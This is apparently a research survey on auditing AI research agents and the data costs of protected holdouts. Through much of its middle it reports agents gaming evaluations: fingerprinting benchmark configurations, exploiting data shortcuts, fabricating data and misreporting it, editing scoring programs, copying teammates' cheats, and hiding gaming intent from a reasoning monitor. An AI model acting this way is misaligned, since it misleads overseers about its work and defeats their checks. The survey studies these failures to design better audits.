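All three runs had looked much better than the simple average during the search. On the holdout, two still beat it, but run 3 was 9% worse. The holdout is too short to settle which methods work. Even run 2's advantage had a one-sided p-value of 0.127, and when Shin rebuilt the dataset from newer figures, run 3 was 4% better than the average.

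The instructions prohibited the agent from combining the original method with others, but also encouraged radical ideas if progress stalled. The log showed, as the scores could not, that in run 2, the most successful search, the agent moved from tuning that method to ranking the forecasters and correcting for their latest error. Without that correction, the holdout error would have been 0.990 instead of 0.811, so run 2 largely addressed a different question from the one Shin asked.

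The audit was still not fully repeatable because Shin's public archive contains the logs and final scripts but not the code of every discarded version. The holdout was new to the agent's workspace, but most of the growth figures were already public, and Shin warns that the language model may have learned about that period in training. A stricter test would use quarters that had not happened yet.

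### The molecular-property study

In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 36 tasks, such as predicting how quickly the liver clears a drug. They call it certifying after the search, in contrast to reusable holdouts, which constrain the search while it runs.

Their agents tried to improve an already strong prediction program. In each search, they could change only one part of it: the description of the molecules, the model, or the training data, including by adding outside measurements. Software restored all the other files before every trial, so the researchers knew which kind of change had produced a gain. The agents had about 100 trials per kind of change on TDC, the largest of three benchmark collections, and about 30 on the other two.

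For each kind of change, the researchers then froze the version with the best average validation result, retrained it and scored it once on test data whose labels the search had never read. Each cell below gives the average gain over the original program, first on validation data, then on test data.

| Collection | Tasks | Molecule description | Model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDC | 22 | 1.3% → 0.1% | 4.1% → 0.3% | 3.2% → 1.3% |
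| MoleculeNet | 10 | 2.0% → 1.0% | 1.8% → 2.3% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Polaris | 4 | 2.8% → −1.4% | 6.6% → 4.2% | 2.2% → −1.9% |

On TDC, a laboratory relying on validation results alone would have chosen the model changes, which turned out to be almost worthless. Choosing the best kind of change separately for each task worked better, with average test gains of 1.3% on TDC, 1.1% on MoleculeNet and 4.2% on Polaris, although only 21 of the 36 tasks improved.

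Ning and colleagues suggest that the TDC model gain vanished because the search had picked the luckiest of a hundred trials on small validation sets. Their data make this less certain. Across seven versions saved during that search, the validation gain rose by 1.4 points and the test gain by 1.6, so the gap between them stayed at about 3.5 points. If the search had kept picking versions that were lucky on the validation sets, the gap should have widened. The gap may instead have come from lucky choices very early in the search, or from a difference between the validation and test molecules.

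The loss on Polaris probably occurred instead because the agents had added measurements from laboratory tests that differed from those behind the benchmark. Adding outside data can also contaminate a public test by accident. A filter that the agents couldn't bypass rejected three datasets that contained between 64% and 89% of the test molecules for a task.

A final test of this kind leaks nothing into the search if researchers use it only once. Ning and colleagues drew their test data from existing benchmarks, so even the first use was not a test on new measurements.

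### How much full records help

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how much complete records help an auditor. DiscoveryAgent is a research agent that saves every query, result and version of its code. The researchers took 50 claims from its work on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They then asked a language model to find the false claims, and repeated the test with five different selections of altered claims.

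They scored the auditor by F1, which is 1 if the auditor flags every false claim and no true one. With the full records, the average F1 was 0.965, roughly what an auditor would get by finding 24 of the 25 false claims and wrongly flagging one true claim. With only the report, the average was 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the records the auditor probably missed most of the false claims.

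How well an audit works also depends on how a system organizes its records. The auditor did less well on records from two other research systems, where the evidence was harder to find. In one case, the researchers had removed the report's warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the change because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Rasheed and colleagues therefore want each claim linked directly to its evidence. They describe an agent that planned to test several cross-validation settings, then edited its code to test only one, and still reported the full comparison.

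Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors inserted into a paper. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 errors each. The four who also had the full records and an audit agent found 3.5. The sample was tiny, and the study can't separate the benefit of the records from that of the agent.

In both experiments, the false claims contradicted the records. An auditor could pass a badly designed study if its report described the bad design accurately. The results also depend on truthful records. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that agents' records are always complete.

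The software that runs an agent's tools, called a harness, usually also writes the record of the agent's run. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and none produced a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. SWE-agent, a popular harness, omitted some of the model's tool calls from the record in 19 of 28 runs. It rejected certain replies, such as those with several calls at once, and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

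A cryptographic seal doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that nobody changed the record afterwards. When the researchers made a harness omit or invent messages during 28 runs, every seal was still valid. Careful reading helped only a little. One language model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%.

A second, independent record worked much better. Software outside the harness logged the messages to and from the model, and the researchers compared this log with the harness's own. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. An open audit should therefore include a log that the laboratory's own harness didn't write.

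### Re-execution by a separate party

Even an accurate record may describe a faulty experiment, so other people should be able to repeat the experiment. This can be difficult without the original code. *RECLAIM* cites an effort that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code. It also finds that AI agents succeed much less often when no code is available.

Publishing a simple way to repeat the calculations helps others audit the work. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) commits its plans before running experiments, keeps records that it can add to but not rewrite, and provides one command that regenerates every reported number without calling an AI model. The command makes the calculations easy to check, but someone still has to rerun the experiments to check the results they are based on.

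Re-execution also has limits. The system in *Beyond the Text* (2026) runs the code behind agent-written papers, but it checks only whether the code supports the claims, not whether the method is sound. A separate party can learn more by changing the analysis. In a genetics project, Queen and colleagues used audit agents to recheck DiscoveryAgent's finding that certain genes were more often suitable drug targets. When the analysis accounted for how thoroughly scientists had studied each gene, only the association with small-molecule drugs remained.

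Running an audit again can also expose faults in the audit itself. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* reports that running three agents on the benchmark revealed a bug in its scoring code that internal checks had missed. The paper recommends treating any task that every agent fails as possibly faulty.

### A public procedure with unpredictable data

The best compromise between openness and secrecy is to publish the procedure but keep the sample unpredictable until the agents have submitted their work. Outsiders can inspect the rules in advance and the data afterwards. The secrecy lasts only until scoring, whereas the items in a sealed panel stay secret for as long as the panel is in use.

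Cruz and Aji propose an examination for language models along these lines. The organizers would publish the scoring rules and computing limits, freeze all submissions, and only then run them on sealed tasks. Afterwards they would release the tasks, code and logs. If anyone found a scoring bug during the event, the organizers would disclose it, fix it and rerun every submission.

The organizers would publish a hash of the encrypted task files in advance so that they could later prove they hadn't switched the tasks. *SlowLab* did the same for its secret random seeds, after combining each seed with a random string called a salt. Once the seed and salt are public, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the seed hasn't changed. Without the salt, an agent could hash every plausible seed until it found a match, which would take about a second for a million seeds.

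A hash doesn't stop a dishonest auditor from trying many seeds and committing to a favorable one. The auditor can rule this out by combining the seed with a number that nobody controls, such as the result of a lottery draw held after the submission deadline.

If an auditor can't release every item, publishing a random half still helps. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* describes a benchmark split this way. Outsiders can inspect the public half, and a model that does much better on the public half than on the private half may have trained on the public items.

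### Weak checks and scarce data

Using unpredictable data doesn't make up for a weak rule. If the tuning range is published, an agent can choose a task where the baseline's best settings lie outside it, and the agent would pass on fresh test items too. A written rule can also be weak because software can't enforce it. Shin's scoring program could keep future data from the agent, but it could not detect whether the agent had disobeyed the instruction not to combine methods.

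Publishing the rules gives outsiders a chance to find such weaknesses, but it gives agents the same chance. If a laboratory runs hundreds of experiments a day and the auditor revises the rules once a year, the agents will probably exploit many weaknesses before anyone fixes them.

Fresh data are also slow to arrive in some fields. Shin's holdout covers 36 quarters, so a new one of the same length would take nine years to collect, and 36 quarters were too few to confirm even a 19% improvement at the usual 5% significance level. New molecular measurements require laboratory work. A generator can produce test cases quickly, but they may differ from the real problem, as in Smith's DNA experiment. People have to write new tasks for every round of a language-model test because the organizers publish the old ones. Cruz and Aji call good tasks the scarce resource in their proposal and suggest attracting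 task writers with public credit and prizes.

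## Do research agents overfit the data or exploit the procedure?

An agent that can read the rules of an audit may find weaknesses that have nothing to do with statistics. A reusable holdout limits how closely a solution can fit one sample of test data, but it can't stop an agent from editing the scoring program, inventing a dataset or choosing a badly tuned baseline. Its usefulness therefore depends on how much agents overfit the data, rather than exploit the procedure, when a score decides which work is kept.

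In most of the gaming that researchers have caught, agents exploited the procedure. But most of the experiments made such exploits easy, and several gave agents little chance to overfit through repeated queries.

### The kernel experiments

Gallego had three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, speed up GPU kernels from two suites. One suite had 10 scientific calculations, such as simulating heat flow, and the other had 12 cryptographic ones. Each run began with a working kernel. In every round, the model saw the current kernel and its detailed results on three configurations, then proposed a change. The software kept the change if the kernel still gave correct answers and scored higher on those three configurations.

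After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final kernel on a held-out configuration that differed in size, parameters or input distribution. The models never saw results from it. Their instructions required code that worked for every configuration, and no prompt encouraged gaming.

Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the original on the tested configurations. On the held-out configuration, 16 of those 53 kernels (30%) either gave wrong answers or failed to beat the original by 5%. Ten of the 16 were slower than the original.

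| Cause of failure | Cases | Example | Speed on tested configurations | Speed on held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting the configuration | 9 | Proof step, Claude | 8.14 times the original | 0.90 times |
| Incorrect code on an untested path | 2 | Table lookup, Gemini | 36.5 times | Wrong answers |
| Strategy fitted to the test statistics | 3 | Sorting points into groups, Gemini | 6.87 times | 1.02 times |
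| Benign | 2 | Wave simulation, Claude | 1.26 times | 1.00 times |

Claude's kernel for a step in a cryptographic proof shows how a fingerprint works. All three tested configurations set a parameter called the degree to 2. In the fourth round, Claude added a fast branch for that value and described it as "the benchmark case". The held-out configuration had degree 3 and used different arithmetic, so it ran through the neglected general code. The instructions had forbidden Claude to build configuration values into the program as constants. The kernel technically complied with this rule because it read the degree at run time and then branched on it.

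Some fingerprints don't appear as branches in the code. In another cryptographic task, Claude rewrote a shared routine in a way that needed more of the chip's fastest memory. The tested mode used the routine three times per thread and became about twice as fast. The held-out mode used it 15 times, ran out of that memory and took about three times as long as the original.

The two incorrect kernels had errors in code that no tested configuration ran. The fitted strategies did not check for the test conditions but happened to suit them. One worked well when the input values were evenly spread and lost its advantage when many were the same. In the benign cases, the original kernel was already close to the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration, so there was almost nothing to gain.

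A language model assigned these causes, and Gallego reviewed its verdicts. A second model, which graded the cases without seeing those verdicts, classified two of the fingerprints as fitted strategies and two of the fitted strategies as benign. By its grading, there are seven fingerprints, two incorrect paths, three fitted strategies and four benign cases. Fingerprinting is the most common cause in both counts.

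All the runs used one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, with one run per model-task pair. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval around the 30% failure rate is roughly 20% to 44%. Gallego also repeated three of Claude's runs. One reproduced a genuine gain, one failed on the held-out configuration again but through a different fingerprint, and one found no improvement.

These results don't clearly support either side of the dispute. A kernel tuned to three configurations has, in a sense, overfitted a sample of three. A reusable holdout could limit this only if the auditor drew many configurations at random from the intended range, instead of using three hand-picked ones that were visible to the models.

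### Removing the disclosed settings

The instructions for three of the cryptographic tasks accidentally named the held-out configuration. In the main runs, four final kernels contained a branch written for that configuration. All four passed the held-out test, so the 30% failure rate doesn't include them.

Gallego then tested the effect of this disclosure by having each model work on each of the three tasks twice, once with the original instructions and once with the held-out settings removed from them. With the settings disclosed, four of the nine final kernels had a branch for them. Without the disclosure, all four branches disappeared.

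GPT-5.5 did add one new branch, with special code for a 32-byte width. This was the held-out value, and the model apparently chose it because a public cryptographic standard uses it. It tuned the code for every width, so the kernel was genuinely fast. Still, removing a setting from the instructions doesn't hide it if a model can guess it from public standards.

The experiment is good evidence that disclosure caused the fingerprints, but weaker evidence that it concealed bad kernels. Seven of the nine kernels passed the held-out test with the settings disclosed, and eight passed without them. The clearest sign of a concealed failure came from GPT-5.5 on a task from lattice cryptography. Its kernel ran at 2.31 times the original speed on the disclosed configuration, but at 0.68 times when the instructions didn't mention that configuration. But on the same task, Claude's and Gemini's kernels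 went from failing to passing when Gallego removed the settings. With one run per condition, chance could explain a change in either direction.

### Shortcuts in the data

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating overfitting from other exploits. They gave seven agents three artificial prediction tasks and told them to improve their scores on a public test set. They then scored the final programs on hidden data without the shortcut, and two language models judged which runs had gamed the task.

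| Task | How an agent could inflate its score | Runs judged as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sources | Look up past values for the same user or device | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | Copy the answers of almost identical training records | 72.5% |
| No signal | Fit the public test labels, which were coin tosses | 16.3% |

In the no-signal task, a program could score reliably above 50% only by fitting the public labels, and few final programs did so. In the other two tasks, most agents inflated their scores by using an overlap between the training and test data, which required no repeated queries.

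A reusable holdout wouldn't have exposed these lookups if the auditor had drawn it from the same users as the training data. A program that stores each user's past values is accurate for those users, so the holdout would confirm its score. The program fails only on new users, so whether the lookup is gaming depends on whether the claim covers new users, whom the basic instructions didn't mention.

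Half of the runs included a rule against such shortcuts. The rule reduced the gaming rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges called gaming contained some sign that the agent knew of the problem, such as naming the shortcut or questioning the method.

Across the three tasks together, the gaming rate also fell with more data, from 70.7% with 100 records to 47.9% with 100,000, but it didn't fall this way in the task with shared sources. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes an honest pattern easier to learn, but that agents still take a shortcut if it remains the easiest way to a high score. A bigger test set, the standard remedy for overfitting, would not remove this kind of shortcut.

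The 16.3% may understate how often agents tried to overfit. In the no-signal task, agents frequently read the public labels and used them to compare models. The judges didn't count this as gaming if the final program contained no trace of it and scored near chance on the hidden data. The two judges disagreed most on this task, with gaming rates of 11.7% and 21.0%.

### Invented data in AI scientist systems

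Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah ran controlled tests on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run a whole research project and write a paper about it. Accounts of these tests disagree about whether the systems peeked at test data. In a talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said they did, but the paper by Luo and colleagues reports that they found none of the leakage they tested for in 40 runs. When Shah presented the work in May 2026, Library Learning Space (2026) reported that both systems had made up data and p-hacked, but did not mention peeking.

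The confusion may come from some impossible scores. Random label noise had limited the expected accuracy to 70% or 80%, yet The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs without having read the test labels. In these four runs and one other, it had tested its method on a small part of the supplied data or on a dataset it generated itself. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs. According to Undark (2026), the final reports sometimes stated that the analysis used the original data.

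Luo and colleagues also measured how strongly test scores influenced the systems' choice of results. They ranked five experiments by training and validation results, then reversed the test scores so that the best experiment appeared to have the worst test result. The share of trials in which The AI Scientist v2 chose the best experiment fell from 82% to 31.5%. The share in which it chose the worst rose from zero to 49%. Agent Laboratory chose the best experiment in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it.

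Choosing a method by its test score is a form of overfitting that a reusable holdout can reduce, but here it would usually have little effect on the reported accuracy. With 10,000 test items, picking the best of five equally good methods inflates a score near 50% by about 0.6 points on average. In the four runs with impossible scores, the substituted data put the reported accuracy 20 to 30 points above the limit.

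A holdout also can't correct a poor choice of task. Luo and colleagues let The AI Scientist v2 choose among benchmarks at five levels of difficulty. When the instructions included the best known scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18% without those scores. Even with a carefully protected holdout, results on an easy benchmark would overstate how useful the method was.

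### Gaming before and after sealing the test

Two studies from October 2026 examined agents that try to improve machine-learning results over long runs. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) began with a pilot in which an agent worked directly on the original code and data behind published scientific benchmarks. The agent severely gamed the evaluation on five of the 12 tasks by reporting results on favorable parts of the test set, using test data to choose models, changing the metric or hard-coding the final outputs.

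Zhong and colleagues then rebuilt the test setup for a larger set of 25 tasks. They repaired the data splits, blocked the research agent's access to the test set and had a separate agent calculate the scores. Another agent read the records of each run for misconduct, and it flagged no runs from any of the four research agents.

The agents still made progress. Their average improvement over the published best results ranged from 4.4% to 10.4%, and on every benchmark, at least one agent beat the published best. The count of improved benchmarks slightly overstates their progress because it uses the best of four results on each, but the averages don't have this problem.

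None of the repairs added noise to scores or counted answers, because the research agents never received a test score. Simply separating the work from its grading may therefore prevent much of the gaming seen so far. The study can't show which repair mattered most, because Zhong and colleagues introduced them together and also changed the set of tasks.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested two of these protections separately, using small open models. The agents could edit everything in their workspace, including the program that calculated the score. They tried to alter that program in half of the runs and never tried to read test data during training. Scoring with a clean copy outside the workspace stopped the tampering from succeeding, but increased typical running time by about 25% to 31%.

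The rate was exactly one half for both models, and the runs were split equally between two agent designs. One design may therefore have altered the program every time and the other never, in which case the average would be a poor predictor of how other agents behave. The same study also ran scripted attacks, which gave clearer results. Locking the scoring program left the test data exposed, and blocking access to the test data left the scoring program exposed. Only the two protections together stopped both attacks.

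*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the other October study, gives no overall gaming rate. In its preliminary experiments, agents rarely gamed a task when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. This seems to conflict with the weak effect of the warning in *BAITBENCH*. The results may differ because the *BAITBENCH* shortcuts look like ordinary modelling, so an agent can take them without doing anything as obvious as writing a false result file. The two studies also used different models.

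### Model auditors as targets

When a language model does the auditing, results are selected partly on its verdicts, so its mistakes matter more than they would in a one-off review.

Li and colleagues measured how well models find gaming in complete records of agents' work. Their benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 records from 13 research tasks, and every record includes gaming. In 41 records, the agent gamed the task on its own. For the other 128, the researchers had a model insert gaming into a real record and adjust the later outputs to match. The median record has 264 commands, only one of which games the task.

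The auditor had to name the offending commands. Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were real offenses. Its F1 score was 0.65. Muse Wonder scored 0.61, and the other six models scored between 0.32 and 0.53.

These scores don't measure how often an auditor would accuse an honest agent, because HackBench contains no honest records. They may also overstate how well auditors detect naturally occurring gaming. A language model screened the records for candidates, so cases that models tend to miss may never have entered the benchmark.

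The auditors in the study by Zhong and colleagues looked much better. Models from three families flagged every known case of gaming from the pilot, and people agreed with their verdicts on a sample of clean runs. But severe cases such as copied predictions are easier to recognize than one covert command in a million-character record. The absence of flags in the main study is therefore good evidence against blatant gaming but weaker evidence against subtle gaming.

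False alarms are a problem too. When Luo and colleagues gave a model the paper, logs and code of a project, it caught 78% of methodological faults but flagged 30% of the projects without the fault in question. If 10% of 1,000 projects had a particular fault, the model would correctly flag about 78 projects and wrongly flag about 270.

Models are even less reliable at judging whether research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety projects. The best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. An audit that relied on such judgements would add a lot of noise to selection.

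AI reviewers' scores can also rise when the science hasn't changed, as Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, found.

Under repeated selection, it matters a great deal whether an auditor's mistakes are random. Suppose the auditor misses 27% of gamed claims. If the misses are independent, an agent that games every claim has about two chances in a million of passing ten audits. If the auditor always misses the same kinds of gaming, agents that use only those kinds pass every time. Selection would then favor them over agents whose gaming is easier to detect.

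Some blind spots seem to be systematic. Gallego recommends searching the code for branches that test configuration values, which would flag every kernel with an explicit fingerprint. However often the auditor repeated this search, it could not find the kernel that ran out of fast memory, because that problem appears only when the program runs under different conditions. A model that reads the code could miss it for the same reason.

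### Cheating that spreads between agents

Gaming can also spread without selection, because agents learn from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent could either fail it or report it.

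In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat didn't solve the problem, because a rejected cheat still gave other agents a working example. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected.

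Seeing an accepted cheat also made agents more likely to cheat on later problems. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Most of the difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's written notes. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore be an easy precaution.

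Warnings from honest agents helped more than rejection did. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning in the team chat, 12 of 80 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

All the tasks were programming problems whose tests no honest solution could fully pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Research agents with a fair chance of passing honestly may copy cheats less often. Agents also cheated when no cheat had been planted, though mostly when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that statement, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with four of 68 agents working in teams without it.

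This complicates open audits, because a public log of rejected claims also provides worked examples of how to game the procedure. A laboratory could publish its logs for people and auditors but keep the rejected submissions out of its research agents' working files.

### Selection over many rounds

No published experiment appears to have selected research agents on audit outcomes for many rounds. AIDE² selected among 100 versions of an agent, but by hidden performance grades rather than by whether their claims survived an audit. Gallego's loop selected kernels for at most 15 rounds, and the model that wrote them stayed the same. Vaid's models didn't change either, so the cheating spread by example.

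The closest evidence comes from training coding models. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues, who had a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of gaming. When they added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, models under strong optimization kept gaming their tasks but wrote reasoning that hid the intention. This training adjusts a model far more thoroughly than copying the best of fifty agents does, and the monitor checked only one kind of evidence. But the result shows that selection for passing an audit can remove the signs of gaming without stopping the gaming.

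The claim that repeatedly selecting research agents with a fixed audit produces agents good only at passing that audit rests on theory and on these related cases. Researchers could test it directly by copying the agents that pass, generation after generation, and measuring each generation on fresh problems, but no one has yet done so.

### Which defenses stop which routes

The verdicts below treat each defense separately and assume that it works as designed. Leakage here means test information that reaches a solution other than through the auditor's answers. The experiments directly support only a few of the verdicts, such as the one that hiding test settings is valuable. The others follow from how each defense works.

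| Route | Reusable holdout | Pass-or-fail answers | Secret or random checks | Re-execution with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky selection | Mostly stops it. The guarantee covers all answers at once, but gains smaller than its tolerance may still be luck. | Stops it only if the pass mark allows for every attempt. A single bit can still report a lucky result. | Partly. Fresh items remove old luck, but choosing the best new score adds more. | Partly. New seeds expose lucky runs, but reused test items keep their sampling error. |
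| Adaptive fitting | Stops large errors. It limits what any series of queries can reveal. | Stops large errors if passes are rare. The auditor can then count the possible answers. | Stops it if each claim gets new items. Scores on a fixed secret set still reveal information. | Fails. The same program gets the same inflated score on the same items. |
| Fingerprinting | Usually fails. It needs many randomly drawn conditions, and audits often use a few fixed ones. | Fails if the settings are public. The agent can write the branches without any feedback. | Best defense. An agent can't name conditions drawn from a huge range, though it can still suit their general pattern. | Partly. Reading the code finds explicit branches, but a rerun under the same conditions succeeds. |
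| Leakage | Fails. The guarantee assumes that the agent has no other access to the holdout. | Fails. Limiting the answers doesn't close the other path. | Works if the items are new, unrelated to the training data and out of the agent's reach. | Mostly works. Logs show which files training read, but not what a model remembers from pretraining. |
| Weak baselines | Fails. It accurately measures an unfair comparison. | Fails. A real gain over a poor baseline passes. | Partly. An agent can't choose a favorable task if the auditor draws the task later. | Works if the auditor retunes the baseline. A plain rerun repeats the unfair comparison. |
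| Fabricated results | Partly. The auditor calculates the holdout score itself but doesn't check other reported results. | Partly. An invented score can't earn a pass, but invented supporting experiments go unnoticed. | Partly. Random inspections deter agents that plan ahead but miss some false claims. | Best defense. Invented results usually fail to reproduce, and an independent log shows whether the runs took place. |

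## How much data does protection cost?

Agents can query a holdout far faster than people, so a guarantee that works for a few dozen queries may be useless for thousands. Whether an auditor has enough data for a guarantee depends on how the amount required scales with the number of queries, k, and the permitted error, α.

If the agents fix all k queries before the auditor draws the holdout, the data needed to keep the error within α grow with (log k)/α². Extra queries then require little more data, but halving the error requires four times as much. If the auditor draws a fresh sample for every query, the agents can adapt their queries freely, but the total data needed grow with about k/α². Private mechanisms fall in between, at about √k/α².

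*Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why the required holdout size, n, grows with the square root of the number of answers, k. The whole interaction must be private with a total ε of about α, the allowed error, because holdout scores can differ from population performance by about ε. Keeping the total at ε over k answers requires adding noise of about √k/(nε) to each one, and that noise must also stay below α. Setting ε equal to α gives an n of about √k/α².

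That rate stood for about a decade, until Gribelyuk and colleagues improved it to √k/α + 1/α² in November 2026. The 1/α² term no longer grows with the number of queries.

### Two hundred agents

Suppose a laboratory runs 200 agents that each query one holdout 50 times. The auditor wants 95% confidence that all 10,000 answers are within one point of population performance. This isn't an extreme workload. *FML-bench* (2026) gave its research agents 100 optimization steps per task, and an agent working at AutoResearch's pace would finish 50 experiments in about four hours.

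For queries fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give

n = ln(2k/β)/(2α²) = ln(400,000)/0.0002 ≈ 64,500

where β is the 5% risk of error. With fresh data, every query needs its own 64,500 items, or 645 million in total. The older private rate gives 100/0.0001, or one million items, before constants and logarithms.

The new rate gives 20,000 items, which is less than the non-adaptive figure and so can't be the whole requirement. The theorem multiplies this rate by an unspecified power of a logarithm, and the logarithm is about 17.5 here. A power of one would raise the requirement to 350,000 items, and a power of two would raise it to about 6 million. Until someone works out the constants, an auditor can't use this result to choose the size of a holdout.

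Pass-or-fail answers can require less data. If the audit ends at the 20th pass, there are about C(10,000, 20), or 4 × 10⁶¹, different submissions the agents could make. By the usual counting argument, about 730,000 items would keep every score the auditor calculates within one point of the truth.

### Practical constants

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) combined the best available proofs to get usable numbers. Its formula shows that the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normally distributed noise to every answer, needs about 34 million items in the 200-agent example. That is a nineteenth of the number needed with fresh data, but 34 times the rough estimate.

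By the same formula, at 95% confidence, the Gaussian mechanism needs less data than splitting only above about 70 queries. Seventy queries take about 28,000 items for an error of 10 points and 2.8 million for an error of one point. The mechanism also needs much more data for higher confidence. At 99.5%, the 200-agent example would need about 120 million items with Gaussian noise, but only 76,000 if the queries were fixed in advance.

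A known attack, a majority vote built from 10,000 queries, would gain only about one point on a holdout of 10 million items that returned exact scores. At this scale, the auditor needs more data to prove the noisy mechanism safe than to withstand the majority vote without noise. The proof still has some value because stronger attacks on exact scores may exist.

The bound that Rogers and colleagues derived for Thresholdout gave no useful guarantee at any size they tested. In the 200-agent example, with a threshold of 0.1 points, the bound requires about 240 million holdout items for a budget of ten disagreements and about 850 million for a budget of 100. By this bound, Thresholdout needs less data than splitting in this example only if the agents rarely overfit their training data.

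Thresholdout did much better in simulation. Rogers and colleagues simulated an analyst who asked up to 40,000 questions, about 200 of which combined earlier answers in a way designed to overfit. With more than 5,000 items and an allowed error of 10 points, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 questions within the limit. Splitting 5,000 items would support about 15 questions at that accuracy. But an auditor usually can't see the true error, so good performance in a simulation doesn't guarantee good performance in a real audit.

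Their remedy, Guess and Check, guarantees some of this good performance. The auditor divides the data into a guess set and a holdout, then uses any method, including Thresholdout, to propose an answer and a margin of error from the guess set. If the holdout confirms the proposal, the agent receives it unchanged. If not, the agent receives a rounded holdout score, and the auditor makes later checks stricter to allow for the extra information.

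At an error of 10 points, Guess and Check did better than splitting once there were about 2,000 items. With at least 8,000 items, it could answer nearly a hundred times as many queries using guesses from Thresholdout as it could using guesses from the Gaussian mechanism. In the 200-agent example, it would need about 460,000 holdout items if every guess were within half a point of the holdout score. After ten failed guesses, it would need roughly 3 million, plus the guess set.

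| Method | Items for 10,000 answers within one point |
|---|---|
| Queries fixed in advance | 64,500 |
| Pass or fail, ending at the 20th pass | 730,000 |
| Guess and Check, ten failed guesses | About 3 million, plus the guess set |
| Gaussian noise | 34 million |
| Thresholdout, ten disagreements | 240 million, plus training data |
| Fresh data for every query | 645 million |

Researchers usually test ImageNet models on the 50,000-image validation set, which is too small for any of these guarantees at an error of one percentage point. Allowing an error of five points divides most of the required dataset sizes by 25. The pass-or-fail audit would then need about 29,000 items, which is realistic, but it could not confirm the small gains that are typical late in a search.

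### Why efficient mechanisms stop at about n² queries

Better algorithms can't entirely remove the need for extra data. In 2014, Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient mechanism with n items can accurately answer about n³ adaptive queries. "Efficient" here means that the time per answer grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of items and the size of each record. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) lowered the limit to about n², which private mechanisms already reach.

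The proof uses a method for catching video pirates. A company streams a television series and puts a watermark, +1 or −1, in each subscriber's copy of every episode. A group of subscribers combines its copies and posts a pirated version. The pirates see only their own marks. If every subscriber received the same mark in an episode, the pirated copy of that episode must carry it too.

An interactive fingerprinting code is a strategy for choosing the marks and accusing subscribers. Each time the company identifies a pirate, it cancels that subscription, and it continues until it has caught the whole group, with few false accusations. Hardt and Ullman had used an older kind of code that is only guaranteed to catch one pirate, so they had to run many codes in a row, which is why their limit was n³.

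In the proof, the subscribers correspond to possible data records, the pirates to the n records in the holdout, and the pirated mark to the mechanism's answer. In each query, the analyst gives every possible record a mark and asks for the average over the population. If the mechanism could read the marks of records outside its holdout, it could calculate that average. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) describes how encryption prevents this. Every record contains its own secret key, and the analyst encrypts each mark with its record's key, so the mechanism can decrypt only the marks of the records it holds.

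Its answers therefore depend slightly on those n marks. A rough calculation shows where n² comes from:

1. An accurate answer has to follow the holdout's marks to some extent. Shared among n records, this gives a correlation of about 1/n with any one of them.
2. After k queries, the evidence against a holdout record adds up to about k/n.
3. For a record outside the holdout, chance alone produces evidence of about √k.
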